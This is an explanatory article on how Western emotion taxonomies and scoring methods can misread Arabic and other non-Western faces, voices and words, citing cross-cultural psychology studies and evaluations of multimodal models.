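# Cultural bias in automated emotion recognition: how Western emotion categories can misread Arabic and other non-Western material

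## Emotion labels and how software assigns them

Automated emotion recognition uses software to name the emotion in text, a picture, a voice or a face. The software nearly always selects from a label set (also called a taxonomy), a fixed list of emotion names that its makers chose in advance. Most lists in use come from American psychology, and some of the evidence behind them consists of judgements about English words. Researchers have therefore asked whether software built on these lists misreads people, stories and pictures from elsewhere, and if so, at what point.

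A page from an Arabic children's storybook shows how hard the second question can be. In *Deciphering Emotions in Children Storybooks*, Asseri, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) gave the page to two multimodal models (language models that take images as well as text), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and prompted each in three ways. Four Arabic-speaking annotators, who assign the labels for such a test, had already agreed on "neutral" (no distinct emotion) because the character looked calm, but five of the six model runs returned "anger".

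The Arabic text on the page appears to describe a conflict, and Asseri and colleagues think it may have influenced the models. If so, the error has little to do with Arab culture, because the models read the Arabic well enough but gave it too much weight relative to the picture. The annotators' answer is also open to doubt. A character who keeps a calm face during a quarrel may be holding back anger, and the list included no word for that.

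### Where the labels come from

Asseri and colleagues took their labels, apart from an added "neutral", from Robert Plutchik, an American psychologist who argued for eight primary emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Plutchik arranged them on a wheel, with joy opposite sadness, anger opposite fear, trust opposite disgust, and surprise opposite anticipation. Each emotion has three strengths, which increase towards the centre. Six Seconds' *Plutchik’s Wheel of Emotions* (2022) gives the example of annoyance, which becomes anger and then rage. The emotions also mix, like colours. Joy and trust make love, according to *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), and Futility Closet's *Plutchik’s Wheel of Emotions* (2019) lists awe as a mix of fear and surprise.

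The eight names come from an evolutionary theory. In *A General Psychoevolutionary Theory of Emotion*, Plutchik (1980) defined an emotion as a chain of events, of which the feeling is only one. For example, an animal meets a threat, judges it dangerous, feels fear, runs away and gains protection. When it meets a member of its own group, it judges it a friend, feels trust, grooms it or shares food, and gains an ally. Plutchik described eight such chains, each dealing with a problem of survival. He meant the list to apply to other animals too, so it ought to hold for every human culture.

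The order of the emotions around the circle is based on narrower evidence, from ratings of English words. Plutchik and H. R. Conte asked judges to compare English emotion words with three reference words on a seven-point scale from "identical" to "completely opposite". They turned the ratings into angles, placing an opposite word at 180 degrees from the reference word and an unrelated one at 90. Forty words spread out around the whole circle, in nearly the order Plutchik had proposed in 1962. A second method, in which judges rated each word on 20 scales of connotation, produced positions that correlated at .90 with the first set. These results are good evidence about English emotion vocabulary, but they don't show where Arabic words would fall.

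In the 1980 chapter, Plutchik gives ten reasons why people's reports of their feelings are a poor guide to their emotions, including that people rarely if ever feel an emotion in a pure state. He also mentions that some languages have no term for depression, but he doesn't see this as an objection to his theory, because an emotion can exist without a name. Software that labels pictures, however, relies on the names. When it must give each picture a single name, it loses the blends of emotions and usually their strength as well, leaving little of Plutchik's wheel except eight words.

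Paul Ekman's list is shorter: anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman called these emotions "basic" because he thought they were separate from one another and had evolved to deal with fundamental life tasks, such as escaping danger or bearing a loss. He described each as a family of related states. The anger family alone has more than 60 facial expressions, all with the brows lowered and drawn together. His strongest evidence was that people in literate and preliterate cultures had largely agreed on how to label emotional faces, though other psychologists dispute how universal such readings are. Ekman thought the case for surprise was weaker, because people in one of two preliterate cultures had not distinguished surprised faces from fearful ones. He presented the paper as a research agenda more than a theory, and left open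 whether contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment and awe belonged on the list. The Paul Ekman Group now names contempt as the best-supported seventh emotion. Developers who use the six labels seldom take Ekman's reservations into account.

The psychologist James Russell described every feeling by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is), rather than as a separate emotion. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980), 36 Canadian students sorted 28 English words into eight groups and arranged the groups in a circle. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. "Calm" fell in the quarter for pleasant feelings with low arousal and "angry" in the opposite quarter, for unpleasant feelings with high arousal, so a model that labels a calm character angry gets both valence and arousal wrong.

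Plutchik placed anger and fear opposite each other in his circle of emotions, because one leads to attack and the other to flight. Russell's circle places them close together, because both are unpleasant and highly aroused. How serious an error it is for a model to mistake fear for anger therefore depends on which circle its testers use. Two dimensions may also be too few. *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* reports that describing the meanings of emotion words in three languages required four dimensions: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability. The control dimension would presumably separate anger from fear.

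*Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, published in Emotion Researcher, makes an evolutionary argument against any short list of emotions. It argues that a fixed number of emotions with sharp boundaries would suit a designed machine, whereas natural selection should produce many states that shade into one another. If that is right, a label set is a convenience, and it is fair to ask whom it is convenient for.

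### From a label set to a score

Developers of an emotion recogniser begin by choosing the labels, usually by adopting an existing list. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (2024), a survey of research on emotion in text, found Ekman's labels in most datasets and Plutchik's in fewer. Most of the papers named no concrete application that could have guided the choice. Psychologists have not agreed on which set of basic emotions is the most accurate, according to an earlier review quoted in *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025), so the choice cannot have been based on their agreement either. A long list also makes annotation more expensive, as *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) points out. According to *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023), this field uses psychological theories mainly as a source of label sets.

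The developers then recruit annotators. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) cites survey evidence that most studies do not report the demographic and cultural background of the people who wrote or labelled the material.

Annotators disagree, so developers must choose a reference label for each item, which many papers call "ground truth". This is the human answer they will score the model against. They usually choose it by majority vote. Asseri and colleagues instead had their four annotators meet and discuss their readings until they agreed. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests whether models predict emotional responses in seven languages, used a strict majority vote and deliberately kept only cases on which native speakers largely agreed. This makes scoring cleaner but removes the cases in which members of one culture disagree.

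Observers can agree on an emotion label and still be wrong. Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*, describe a person who feels disgust but is labelled "anger", and a mourner whose smile is mistaken for happiness. They suggest that the people in the pictures should label their own emotions, but acknowledge that some people have little insight into what they feel. Drawn characters cannot report their feelings, so the only standard available for a storybook is the judgement of competent readers.

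Once developers have reference labels, they train a model on labelled examples or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on examples of the task. Alternatively, they prompt a general-purpose model by showing it the picture and asking it to choose one label from the list. Some answers aren't on the list, and the developers have to match them to labels that are. Asseri and colleagues, for instance, mapped synonyms onto their nine labels before scoring.

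In a small invented example of scoring, human annotators assign reference labels to ten pictures: five happiness, three anger and two neutral. A model labels the same pictures but never assigns "neutral".

| Reference label | Model answers "happiness" | Model answers "anger" | Model answers "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (5 pictures) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger (3 pictures) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Neutral (2 pictures) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

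Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the reference labels, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall and precision are calculated separately for each label. Recall is the share of items people gave a certain label that the model labeled the same way. It is 3 out of 3 for anger and 0 out of 2 for neutral. Precision is the share of items the model gave a certain label that people labeled the same way. The model used "anger" five times and people agreed three times, so precision for anger is 60%. Precision for neutral is undefined because the model never used that label.

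Each label's F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 1.00 for happiness, 0.75 for anger and, by convention, 0 for neutral. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, 0.58, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The annotators and the model each labelled half the pictures "happiness", so by chance they would agree on that label for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pictures. The product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for anger and 0.2 × 0 = 0 for neutral, for a total of 0.40. Kappa divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

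The same fault produces scores of 80%, 0.67 and 0.58, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell what went wrong. The recall for each label shows the fault. A similar problem occurred in the storybook study, where recall for "neutral" averaged 6% across the six runs.

### Where cultural error can enter

Cultural error can enter this process through the label set, the reference labels, what the model has learned, and how people use its output.

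A label set may lack an emotion that local readers would name at once, or it may split what they regard as one feeling. Asseri and colleagues thought their own list might miss culturally specific aspects of Arabic stories, and they proposed that later studies add embarrassment, pride and concepts particular to the culture.

Reference labels can be wrong for a culture even when the list of emotions is adequate. Annotators from outside the culture may misjudge a custom, and when the label is decided by majority vote, two such annotators outvote one who knows the custom.

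A model may attach the wrong feeling to a gesture or a proverb because it has learned mainly from Western text and pictures, because it reads Arabic poorly, or because it interprets images poorly. All of these failures can produce the same wrong label, so testers can separate them only by changing one thing at a time, for example by covering the text on the storybook page and asking the model again.

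Finally, people can misinterpret a correct label. In a school where children learn to keep a straight face in front of adults, software may correctly label a pupil's face as neutral, and a teacher may take this to mean that the pupil is bored. Making the model more accurate would not prevent this mistake, because the label is already correct.

### Why accuracy cannot test a label set

Of these four sources of error, a gap in the label set is the hardest for scoring to detect. If the testers in the invented example delete "neutral" from the list and start again, the annotators have to label the two blank faces either happy or angry. If they choose angry as the less bad fit, accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, and macro F1 and kappa both rise to 1, even though the pictures and the model's answers are the same.

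With any closed list of emotions, both the model's label and the reference label come from the list, and an answer counts as an error when the two differ. An emotion that isn't on the list can never be the reference label, so missing it never counts as an error.

*Emotions and Life*, Metapsychology's review of a textbook by Plutchik, describes the Japanese emotion *amae* as a gratifying sense of dependence on a person or institution. Annotators limited to Plutchik's eight emotion names might label a scene of *amae* as trust. A model that chose the same label would be scored as correct, and the results would not show that the scene had expressed anything other than trust.

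Recent benchmarks still have this weakness. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) presents a benchmark and cites its alignment with established psychological taxonomies as evidence of content validity, meaning that the test covers what it ought to cover. The alignment shows that the benchmark fits the taxonomies, but neither it nor a high score shows that the taxonomies fit the people they are applied to. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), which tested models on images with a different list of eight emotions, is more cautious about its own labels. It reports odd labels in its data, finds the same problem in earlier datasets and in the models' answers, and suggests that the taxonomy might be the cause. If people and models chose the same odd label, it would count as agreement.

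Researchers need evidence from outside a list of emotion labels to judge whether the list is adequate. They can let annotators answer in their own words or add "other" to the choices. They can also publish how often annotators disagreed before the vote, since people who find no fitting word often choose different poor ones. But disagreement is an unreliable sign, because annotators may all pick the same poor word, as they did with the two blank faces.

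### Language and country as stand-ins for culture

Researchers who compare cultures generally classify people by native language or country, both of which are easy to record. *Tears or Cheers?* uses seven languages to represent seven cultures. Asseri and colleagues describe their annotators as native Arabic speakers, fluent in the formal standard language and in colloquial varieties, but do not name a country.

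Treating Arabic speakers as one cultural group is a bold shortcut. More than twenty countries count as Arab, and Asseri and colleagues note that the standard language exists alongside more than 25 regional dialects. Arabic speakers also differ in nationality, occupation and religion. Some are graduates of English-language universities, who may have learned part of their emotional vocabulary from English and are easy for a university laboratory to recruit. Grouping people by country has a different drawback, because most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreign nationals. When four annotators agree that a character looks neutral, their agreement shows how four Arabic speakers read the page. Readers in Rabat or Muscat might well read it the same way, but that would need to be tested.

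## Reading emotion from faces and voices across cultures

Most software that reads faces assumes that human biology leads people everywhere to make roughly the same face when they are angry, so the same label can be used for all of them. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) lists widely used collections of faces and recorded speech whose labels typically come from a fixed set of basic emotions. Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, argues that psychologists and engineers found each other's work compatible because both relied on pictures of faces and names of emotions. If a facial expression matches a given emotion only in some cultures, software that learns this match will misread faces in the others, even if it detects the expression accurately.

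Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes a program that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The figures add up to 100%, as they would if the program had to divide its rating among the emotions on its list.

### Ekman's experiments in New Guinea

To test whether expressions are universal, Ekman and his colleagues looked in New Guinea and Borneo for people who had not learned them from Western films or visitors. In the simplest design, known as forced choice, they showed a photograph of a posed face and asked the participant to choose a word from a short list. They tried this with 32 Fore adults in Papua New Guinea, who had had more contact with Westerners than other Fore, and with 15 Sadong adults in Borneo.

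Ekman and Wallace Friesen reversed the task in 1971 for more isolated Fore. They told a very short story, such as one about a person who faces a dangerous animal and feels afraid, and asked the listener to point to the matching photograph. Adults chose from three photographs. The study included 189 adults and 130 children. Ekman later reported on 34 Dani adults in the Indonesian part of the island.

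In *Universality Reconsidered*, Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett (2018) review these studies alongside later ones. They say such tasks give moderate to strong support for universal expressions, with agreement of 70% to 90% in the best results. They warn that some early reports may describe the same people twice. For instance, a 1975 report on the Fore lists the same sample sizes as an earlier report, 189 adults and 130 children.

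Ekman also reversed the experiment, asking people in New Guinea to show how they would look if, say, their child had died, and playing the recordings to Americans. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, the Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, except for fear and surprise. The overall result is harder to explain away than those of the photograph studies because the New Guineans made the faces themselves rather than choosing from American poses, though the Americans still picked their answers from a list.

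### How a list of answers raises agreement

Suppose a listener hears the story of the dangerous animal and has to choose between a gasping face, a smiling face and a pouting face. She can pick the gasping face without understanding fear as a separate emotion. The story is unpleasant, which rules out the smile, and tense, which rules out the pout. She scores 100%, compared with 33% for random guessing. If the researchers replace the smile and the pout with two other unpleasant, tense faces, she has to guess, and her expected score falls to 33%. A high score may therefore show only that she can read valence and arousal.

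A list also lets people answer by elimination. Someone who has already used "happiness", "anger" and "sadness" for earlier faces tends to give an unfamiliar face one of the remaining words. According to Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett, the stories may also teach participants the emotion concept that the experiment is meant to detect.

Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2019) tested how much agreement the matching task itself could produce. They chose emotion concepts that have no single English word, made up a vocal sound for each, and asked Americans, Chinese participants and members of the Hadza, a largely hunter-gatherer people of northern Tanzania, to match the sounds to stories. Participants matched them as intended more often than chance would predict. Because the sounds were newly invented, participants could not have inherited the ability to recognise them, so above-chance matching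 does not by itself prove that an expression is innate.

The Fore may well have recognised anger as anger, and none of this shows that Ekman's participants were guessing. But the method could not distinguish recognising anger from judging whether a face looked pleasant or unpleasant, and later researchers set out to remove the help it gave participants.

### Sorting and free naming

For *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Maria Gendron, Debi Roberson, Lisa Feldman Barrett and a colleague took photographs of faces to the Himba, a herding people of Namibia. Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known defender of the constructionist view, which holds that people construct emotions in the moment from bodily feeling, context and learned concepts, so a face has no fixed emotional meaning. The researchers expected the Western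 pattern to depend on the emotion words included in earlier experiments.

Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren’t As Universal As Scientists Have Thought* reports that researchers compared 54 Himba from two remote villages with 68 American visitors to Boston's Museum of Science. Participants sorted photographs of faces into piles. In each culture, one group sorted freely and the other had emotion words to guide it. The researchers included neutral faces and gave the free sorters no labels so that nobody could work by elimination, as the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* explains.

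Without emotion words to guide the sorting, the Americans' piles had features of the supposedly universal pattern, but the Himba's did not. When given the words, both groups moved closer to the pattern, though Gendron and colleagues still found substantial differences between them. The second result matters most for software because an annotator in Namibia who receives a list of emotion names will give answers that look more Western than their unprompted ones, and the developer will see only the prompted answers.

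When researchers asked an open question ("What is this person feeling?"), agreement with the predicted emotions fell further. Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett report that Himba, Hadza and Trobriand participants rarely offered the expected emotion word. Many instead described what the person was doing, such as smiling, looking, smelling something or "crying at a death", whereas Americans usually named a feeling.

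Defenders of universal expressions can fairly object that free naming tests how people talk as well as what they see. A Himba woman who calls a man "laughing" probably has some idea of his mood, and a researcher who counted "crying at a death" as sadness would find more agreement than one who required the word "sadness". But this objection doesn't fully explain the low scores. The same participants rarely confused pleasant faces with unpleasant ones, so they understood the photographs and the task.

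Vocabulary cannot be the whole problem in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed adolescents there the wide-eyed, gasping face that researchers in Ekman's tradition label fear. The adolescents consistently took it to mean that the person was about to attack. A program that labelled the face "fear" would be correct by American reference labels but wrong by Trobriand ones. The mistake could matter, because people comfort someone who is frightened and back away from someone who threatens them.

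People from different cultures agreed more when researchers asked about broader qualities of an expression. Crivelli's team showed 32 Trobriand adolescents photographs of Fore people's spontaneous expressions. The adolescents' ratings of valence and arousal largely matched those of Americans, but their emotion names did not. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies, but Hadza participants also distinguished pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. These experiments would better support software that reported only how pleasant and how activated a face looked than software that reported "disgust".

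Part of the dispute is over how much agreement is enough. In 1994, Ekman required only that people choose the predicted emotion more often than chance. Other psychologists proposed 70% to 90% as the mark of strong support, and Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett call anything below 40% weak. With six words to choose from, guessing gives about 17% agreement. A rate of 35% would be about twice that and meet Ekman's criterion, but 65% of the answers would still differ from the prediction. Exceeding chance may be the more interesting result for a theory of human evolution, but a developer who uses the prediction as a reference label has to worry about the 65%.

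Voices show the same pattern. In 2010 Disa Sauter and colleagues told Himba listeners a short story and had them choose which of two sounds, such as a laugh and a scream, fit it. The listeners matched English speakers' sounds to all six of Ekman's emotions more often than chance. In *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (2014), Gendron and her co-authors let Himba listeners describe such sounds freely. Only sounds of amusement produced high agreement, around 80% and about the same as among Americans, according to *Hearing emotion in voices*, a set of notes accompanying Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*. Laughter may be the best candidate for a sound that people everywhere understand.

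### East Asian and Western observers

Studying small-scale societies is a good way to test a claim about human nature, but few people in them will encounter emotion recognition software soon. In 2012, Rachael Jack and colleagues at Glasgow compared 15 Western and 15 East Asian observers without using posed photographs.

A computer generated short animations of faces making random movements, such as raising a brow or stretching a lip. Each observer saw 4,800 animations and, for each one, chose one of the six basic emotions or "don't know", then rated the emotion's intensity. Most animations resembled no particular emotion, but some happened to resemble what the observer thought of as, for example, anger. From the answers, Jack and colleagues could reconstruct which movements each person expected in an angry face.

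The Westerners' reconstructed faces fell into six distinct groups, one for each emotion, while the East Asians' overlapped, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. East Asian observers also relied more on early movements around the eyes to judge how intense an emotion was. A system that relies mainly on the mouth could miss these cues.

This is strong evidence that expectations about faces differ, because the researchers did not decide in advance what any expression should look like. They did, however, choose the six emotion names, so the overlap might mean either that East Asian observers picture fear and surprise as similar faces or that the six words do not match how these observers divide emotions. The experiment also measured what people expect faces to look like, which may differ from how faces look in a quarrel or at a funeral.

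### The case for universal expressions

Evidence for universality also comes from studies of groups other than the Fore. In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined 97 studies in which people judged emotions across cultures from faces, voices and other cues. People everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance, but they were about nine percentage points more accurate on average when the person they were judging came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other.

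Elfenbein and Ambady compare emotional expressions to dialects. Speakers of two dialects understand one another, with some loss, because they share most of the language. *Vocal communication across cultures* applies the comparison to voices and adds that differences must have a limit, since frowns are unlikely ever to serve as smiles. The dialect account fits a great deal of evidence, including studies in which people recognize emotions across cultures imperfectly but far better than chance. If the account is correct, software should be moderately less accurate in other cultures, extra training on local faces could reduce that loss, and the emotion labels would not need to be replaced.

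The weakness of the meta-analysis is that most of its studies gave participants a list of words to choose from. Combining 97 results reduces the influence of chance, but it can't remove a bias that most of them share. This criticism applies less to the finding that people recognize emotions better in their own group, because a list of words would help them judge foreigners just as much.

In a 2021 study, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software, rather than observers in each country, to analyse 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, recorded at events such as weddings and sports (summarised in Lindquist, 2022). One neural network scored the faces for 16 kinds of expression, including awe, triumph, doubt and concentration, and a separate analysis identified what was happening in each video. The researchers then tested whether the same expressions accompanied the same events in different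 parts of the world, for instance whether faces scored as awe appeared around fireworks. About 70% of the pattern of associations was the same across 12 world regions.

The study deserves its prominence. It examined people going about their lives instead of actors, used 16 categories instead of six, and did not rely on villagers interpreting a foreign researcher's story. Such regular links between expressions and events would be very surprising if expressions were purely local conventions.

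Constructionists answer that the network learned its 16 emotion labels from English-speaking raters in India, then applied those raters' judgements to everyone. A network trained this way cannot discover that a face it scores as awe means something else in Cairo, because it scores faces by how closely they resemble the ones its raters called awe. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), from Barrett's group, examines a similar problem in brain studies that were guided by emotion labels from the start.

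The reply undermines the claim that people at fireworks all over the world feel the emotion that English speakers call awe, since nobody asked them what they felt. The finding that similar faces accompany similar events in many countries still stands, because a badly chosen name would not create that pattern.

The two camps also disagree less about the extremes than their rhetoric suggests. According to the essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, each has spent a career attacking a caricature. Barrett attacks the view that every emotion word matches one inborn program, and Ekman attacks the view that expressions are pure convention. In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (2023), van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger tried to reconcile the theories by using basic emotion theory to explain states of the body and constructionism to explain feelings.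 The dispute continued when Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling*.

### How often angry people scowl

All these experiments test how observers interpret a face, but an employer or teacher who buys emotion recognition software usually wants to know what the person feels. The Association for Psychological Science commissioned five scientists with opposing views to review the evidence on whether faces reveal feelings. They spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies and published the result as *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019).

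Researchers have found that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Elsewhere Barrett has said under 30%, and an article in Scientific American gives about 35%. The 35% figure counts partial scowls and comes from studies of urban cultures, so it may not hold in a Bedouin camp or a Himba village. By all three estimates, angry people usually don't scowl, and they may instead cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp.

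People also scowl without being angry, for example when they concentrate. As an invented example, suppose a program treats every scowl as anger, and the person it watches is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments. If the person scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 4% of the other 950, that makes 15 angry scowls and 38 others. The program reports anger 53 times, is right 15 times (28%), and misses 35 of the 50 angry moments. A scowl is still informative, since it raises the chance of anger from 5% to 28%, but it is poor grounds for telling anyone that an employee is angry.

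Emotions are easier to tell apart in posed faces than in real life. *More than just smiling*, which compares the expressions of 22 positive emotions, found real but small differences. For example, people raised their cheeks 28% more often in amusement than across the whole set. In posed basic emotions, by contrast, the paper says frowning is 200% more likely for anger than for the others. A program trained on poses will therefore learn to rely on clearer signals than real life provides. Even poses vary, however. According to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, people portraying anger may scowl, frown or laugh.

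Observers use context to infer what an expression alone does not show, often without noticing. Barrett describes a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams in which she was triumphant but looks terrified, with her mouth wide open. An annotator who saw only the cropped face would probably label it "fear".

In *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, ten judges without such context each watched 100 face videos and chose among five categories, so guessing would give 20%. They identified fear 19% of the time, amusement 33%, and disgust and neutral 44%. Unlike the judges, a machine-learning classifier did better than chance on fear, which suggests that faces carry some information about specific emotions, perhaps in movements too slight for people to notice. Because the judges did no better than chance on fear, a majority vote among human observers would have been a useless reference label for it.

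Software can measure facial movements without identifying an emotion. Ekman and colleagues devised a system for describing expressions as combinations of muscle movements, and *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* treats naming the emotion as a further step that raises difficult questions about whether the name is valid. In 2020 a subsidiary of Canon installed doors in its Beijing office that opened when people smiled. Even if such a door detects every smile correctly, the company would be wrong to assume that the people smiling are happy.

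Larger models and larger collections of video have not resolved the century-old debate about how people form and express emotions. India New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026) describes a new analysis by Barrett and other Northeastern researchers of why machine learning has failed to do so. Better software can find a pattern in faces more reliably, but it cannot establish from the faces alone that the pattern is anger, because a person has to supply that label.

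### Arabic speakers judging faces, and Arabic voices

The most direct evidence on how Arabic speakers read emotion from faces comes from a 2013 study by Mary Kayyal and James Russell, who proposed the circle of valence and arousal. They showed Americans and Palestinians spontaneous expressions that Ekman had photographed in Papua New Guinea. For 17 of the faces, Ekman had named the basic emotion, or blend of two, that each should convey. Participants could accept or reject each emotion on a list instead of having to choose one. One group of Palestinians answered in English and another in Arabic, which helps separate the effects of language and culture.

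| Group | Participants | Faces whose most popular label was the predicted one | How often participants accepted the predicted label | Basic emotions accepted per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, in English | 60 | 4 of 17 | 65% | 2.3 |
| Palestinians, in English | 60 | 5 of 17 | 55% | 2.3 |
| Palestinians, in Arabic | 44 | 4 of 17 | 44% | 1.5 |

Ekman's labels did badly with all three groups. The predicted label was the Americans' most common answer for only four faces, no more than for Palestinians answering in Arabic, so the results do not fit a simple explanation in which Western labels suit Westerners and fail Arabs. Most participants also saw more than one emotion in a face.

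Acceptance rates differ by 10 points between Americans and Palestinians who both answered in English, and by 11 points between Palestinians answering in English and in Arabic, so language seems to matter about as much as nationality. Part of the second gap may have little to do with faces. Palestinians answering in Arabic accepted fewer emotions per face (1.5 against 2.3), which makes them less likely to accept the predicted one. The Arabic words may also differ in meaning from their English translations. The two Palestinian groups could differ in schooling as well, since one was comfortable answering in English.

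For voices, the evidence comes from the reverse case, in which English speakers listen to Arabic. Georgia Chronaki and colleagues (2018) played recordings in English, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic to 80 native English speakers, both children and adults, who had to recognise anger, happiness, sadness, fear or a neutral tone. The listeners did better than chance in every language, with their best results in English and their worst in Arabic.

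Unfamiliarity alone probably does not explain why Arabic came last, because Chinese is hardly closer to English. Arabic speakers may use pitch or loudness in ways that English listeners misjudge, or the Arabic recordings may simply have been less clear. These explanations cannot be separated in a study without Arabic listeners. If Arabic speakers found the same recordings easy and the English ones difficult, the likely cause would be culture or language. If they also struggled with the Arabic recordings, the likely cause would be the actors.

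Either way, a company that hires English speakers to label Arabic calls would get reference labels that are more accurate than chance but less accurate than those for its English calls.

### Differences between groups in software scores

Commercial software can also read groups differently within one country. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran 400 photographs of professional basketball players in the United States through two systems. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, rated Black players as angrier than white players, even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

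These differences in scores are not strictly error rates, because nobody knew what the players felt. But a difference that remains between equally broad smiles is hard to explain by the players' moods, or by Ekman's list, since the systems applied the same emotion names to everyone. The more likely source is what the systems had learned from their training pictures.

A school in Amman or Riyadh cannot use Rhue's results to predict how the software would perform there. A test for Arab users would need Arab faces labeled by Arab annotators, and a fair test of the effect of headscarves would need photographs of the same women with and without one. If the emotion the software reported changed while the expression stayed the same, the scarf would be the cause.

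## Arabic emotion words and their English translations

Palestinians who judged Ekman's New Guinea photographs in Arabic accepted his labels less often than Palestinians who answered in English. This may be partly because of the words themselves. An Arabic speaker who rejects *ghadab* for a face that an English speaker calls angry may see the same feeling but use the word more sparingly. Russell and Kayyal (2013), in *Language and Emotion*, tested this possibility by checking whether people apply accepted translations to the same faces.

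Researchers usually choose the words for such studies by back-translation. One translator translates the English word into Arabic, another translates the result back into English, and the researchers keep the pair if this produces the original word. This method gives *farah* for happiness, *huzn* for sadness and *ghadab* for anger. It shows that each word is the other's closest match, but not how close their meanings are.

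### Testing translations on faces

Russell and Kayyal recruited 60 Americans and 60 Palestinians who answered in English, and 42 Palestinians who answered in Arabic. Everyone rated how well each of 12 words described the emotions in 22 facial expressions, so each group gave each word a profile of 22 ratings. Two words counted as equivalent only if their profiles were highly correlated (the same faces suited both) and their breadth was similar (people applied both about equally freely).

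An invented example with four faces, rated from 0 to 10, shows why both tests are necessary.

| Word | Face A | Face B | Face C | Face D | Average (breadth) | Correlation with the English word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Arabic word 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Arabic word 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | −1 |

People rank the faces in exactly the same order with Arabic word 1 as with the English word, but they use the Arabic word half as readily. They use Arabic word 2 as readily as the English word, but for the wrong faces. A researcher who calculated only the correlation would accept word 1 as a translation, and one who compared only the averages would accept word 2.

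In the study, every pair of words differed with culture or language except happiness and *farah*. The pairs that differed included sadness and *huzn*, and anger and *ghadab*. Happiness was probably easier to match because a smile is hard to confuse with a scowl. Anger, disgust and fear can all describe similar unpleasant expressions, so a small difference in what one of these words covers will change the ratings for the others.

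As with the New Guinea photographs, a gap between Americans and English-speaking Palestinians suggests a cultural difference, while a gap between the two Palestinian groups suggests an effect of the words. This does not fully separate the two effects, because people often carry the meanings of their first language into a second language. A Palestinian who reads "anger" may think *ghadab* and rate the face accordingly, so some of the apparent cultural difference in the English-language comparison could come from Arabic vocabulary. In either case, developers cannot avoid the problem by giving Arab annotators the English label list, since the annotators may not use the English words as Americans do.

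### Words that share meanings in 2,474 languages

Studies that use faces test only part of what an emotion word means. Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared 2,474 spoken languages without using faces or participants. They looked for colexification, which is when one word names two concepts. English "funny", for example, means both odd and humorous. Languages tend to use one word for concepts that their speakers find similar, so shared words roughly indicate which meanings are close. Jackson and colleagues used these links to build networks of concepts, which they compared across language families.

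*Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing*, the researchers' plain-language account in Behavioral Scientist, gives "love" as an example. Words for love are linked with "like" and "want" in Indo-European languages, which include English, but with "pity" and "grief" in the Austronesian languages of the Pacific. A correct dictionary translation of "love" into an Austronesian language can therefore leave an English reader unaware of the link with grief.

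Emotion concepts varied far more between language families than colour concepts such as red and blue did. Colour provides a baseline because patchy word lists or accidental double meanings would produce some variation in any vocabulary. Geographically closer families had more similar emotion networks, probably because of migration, trade and conquest.

Every family also separated emotions mainly by valence and arousal. Joy and fear were far apart, as were sadness and anger. This is consistent with the experiments on faces, where people from different cultures agreed more on pleasantness than on emotion names. It also suggests that an Arabic translation of "unpleasant and agitated" would lose less meaning than a translation of "disgusted".

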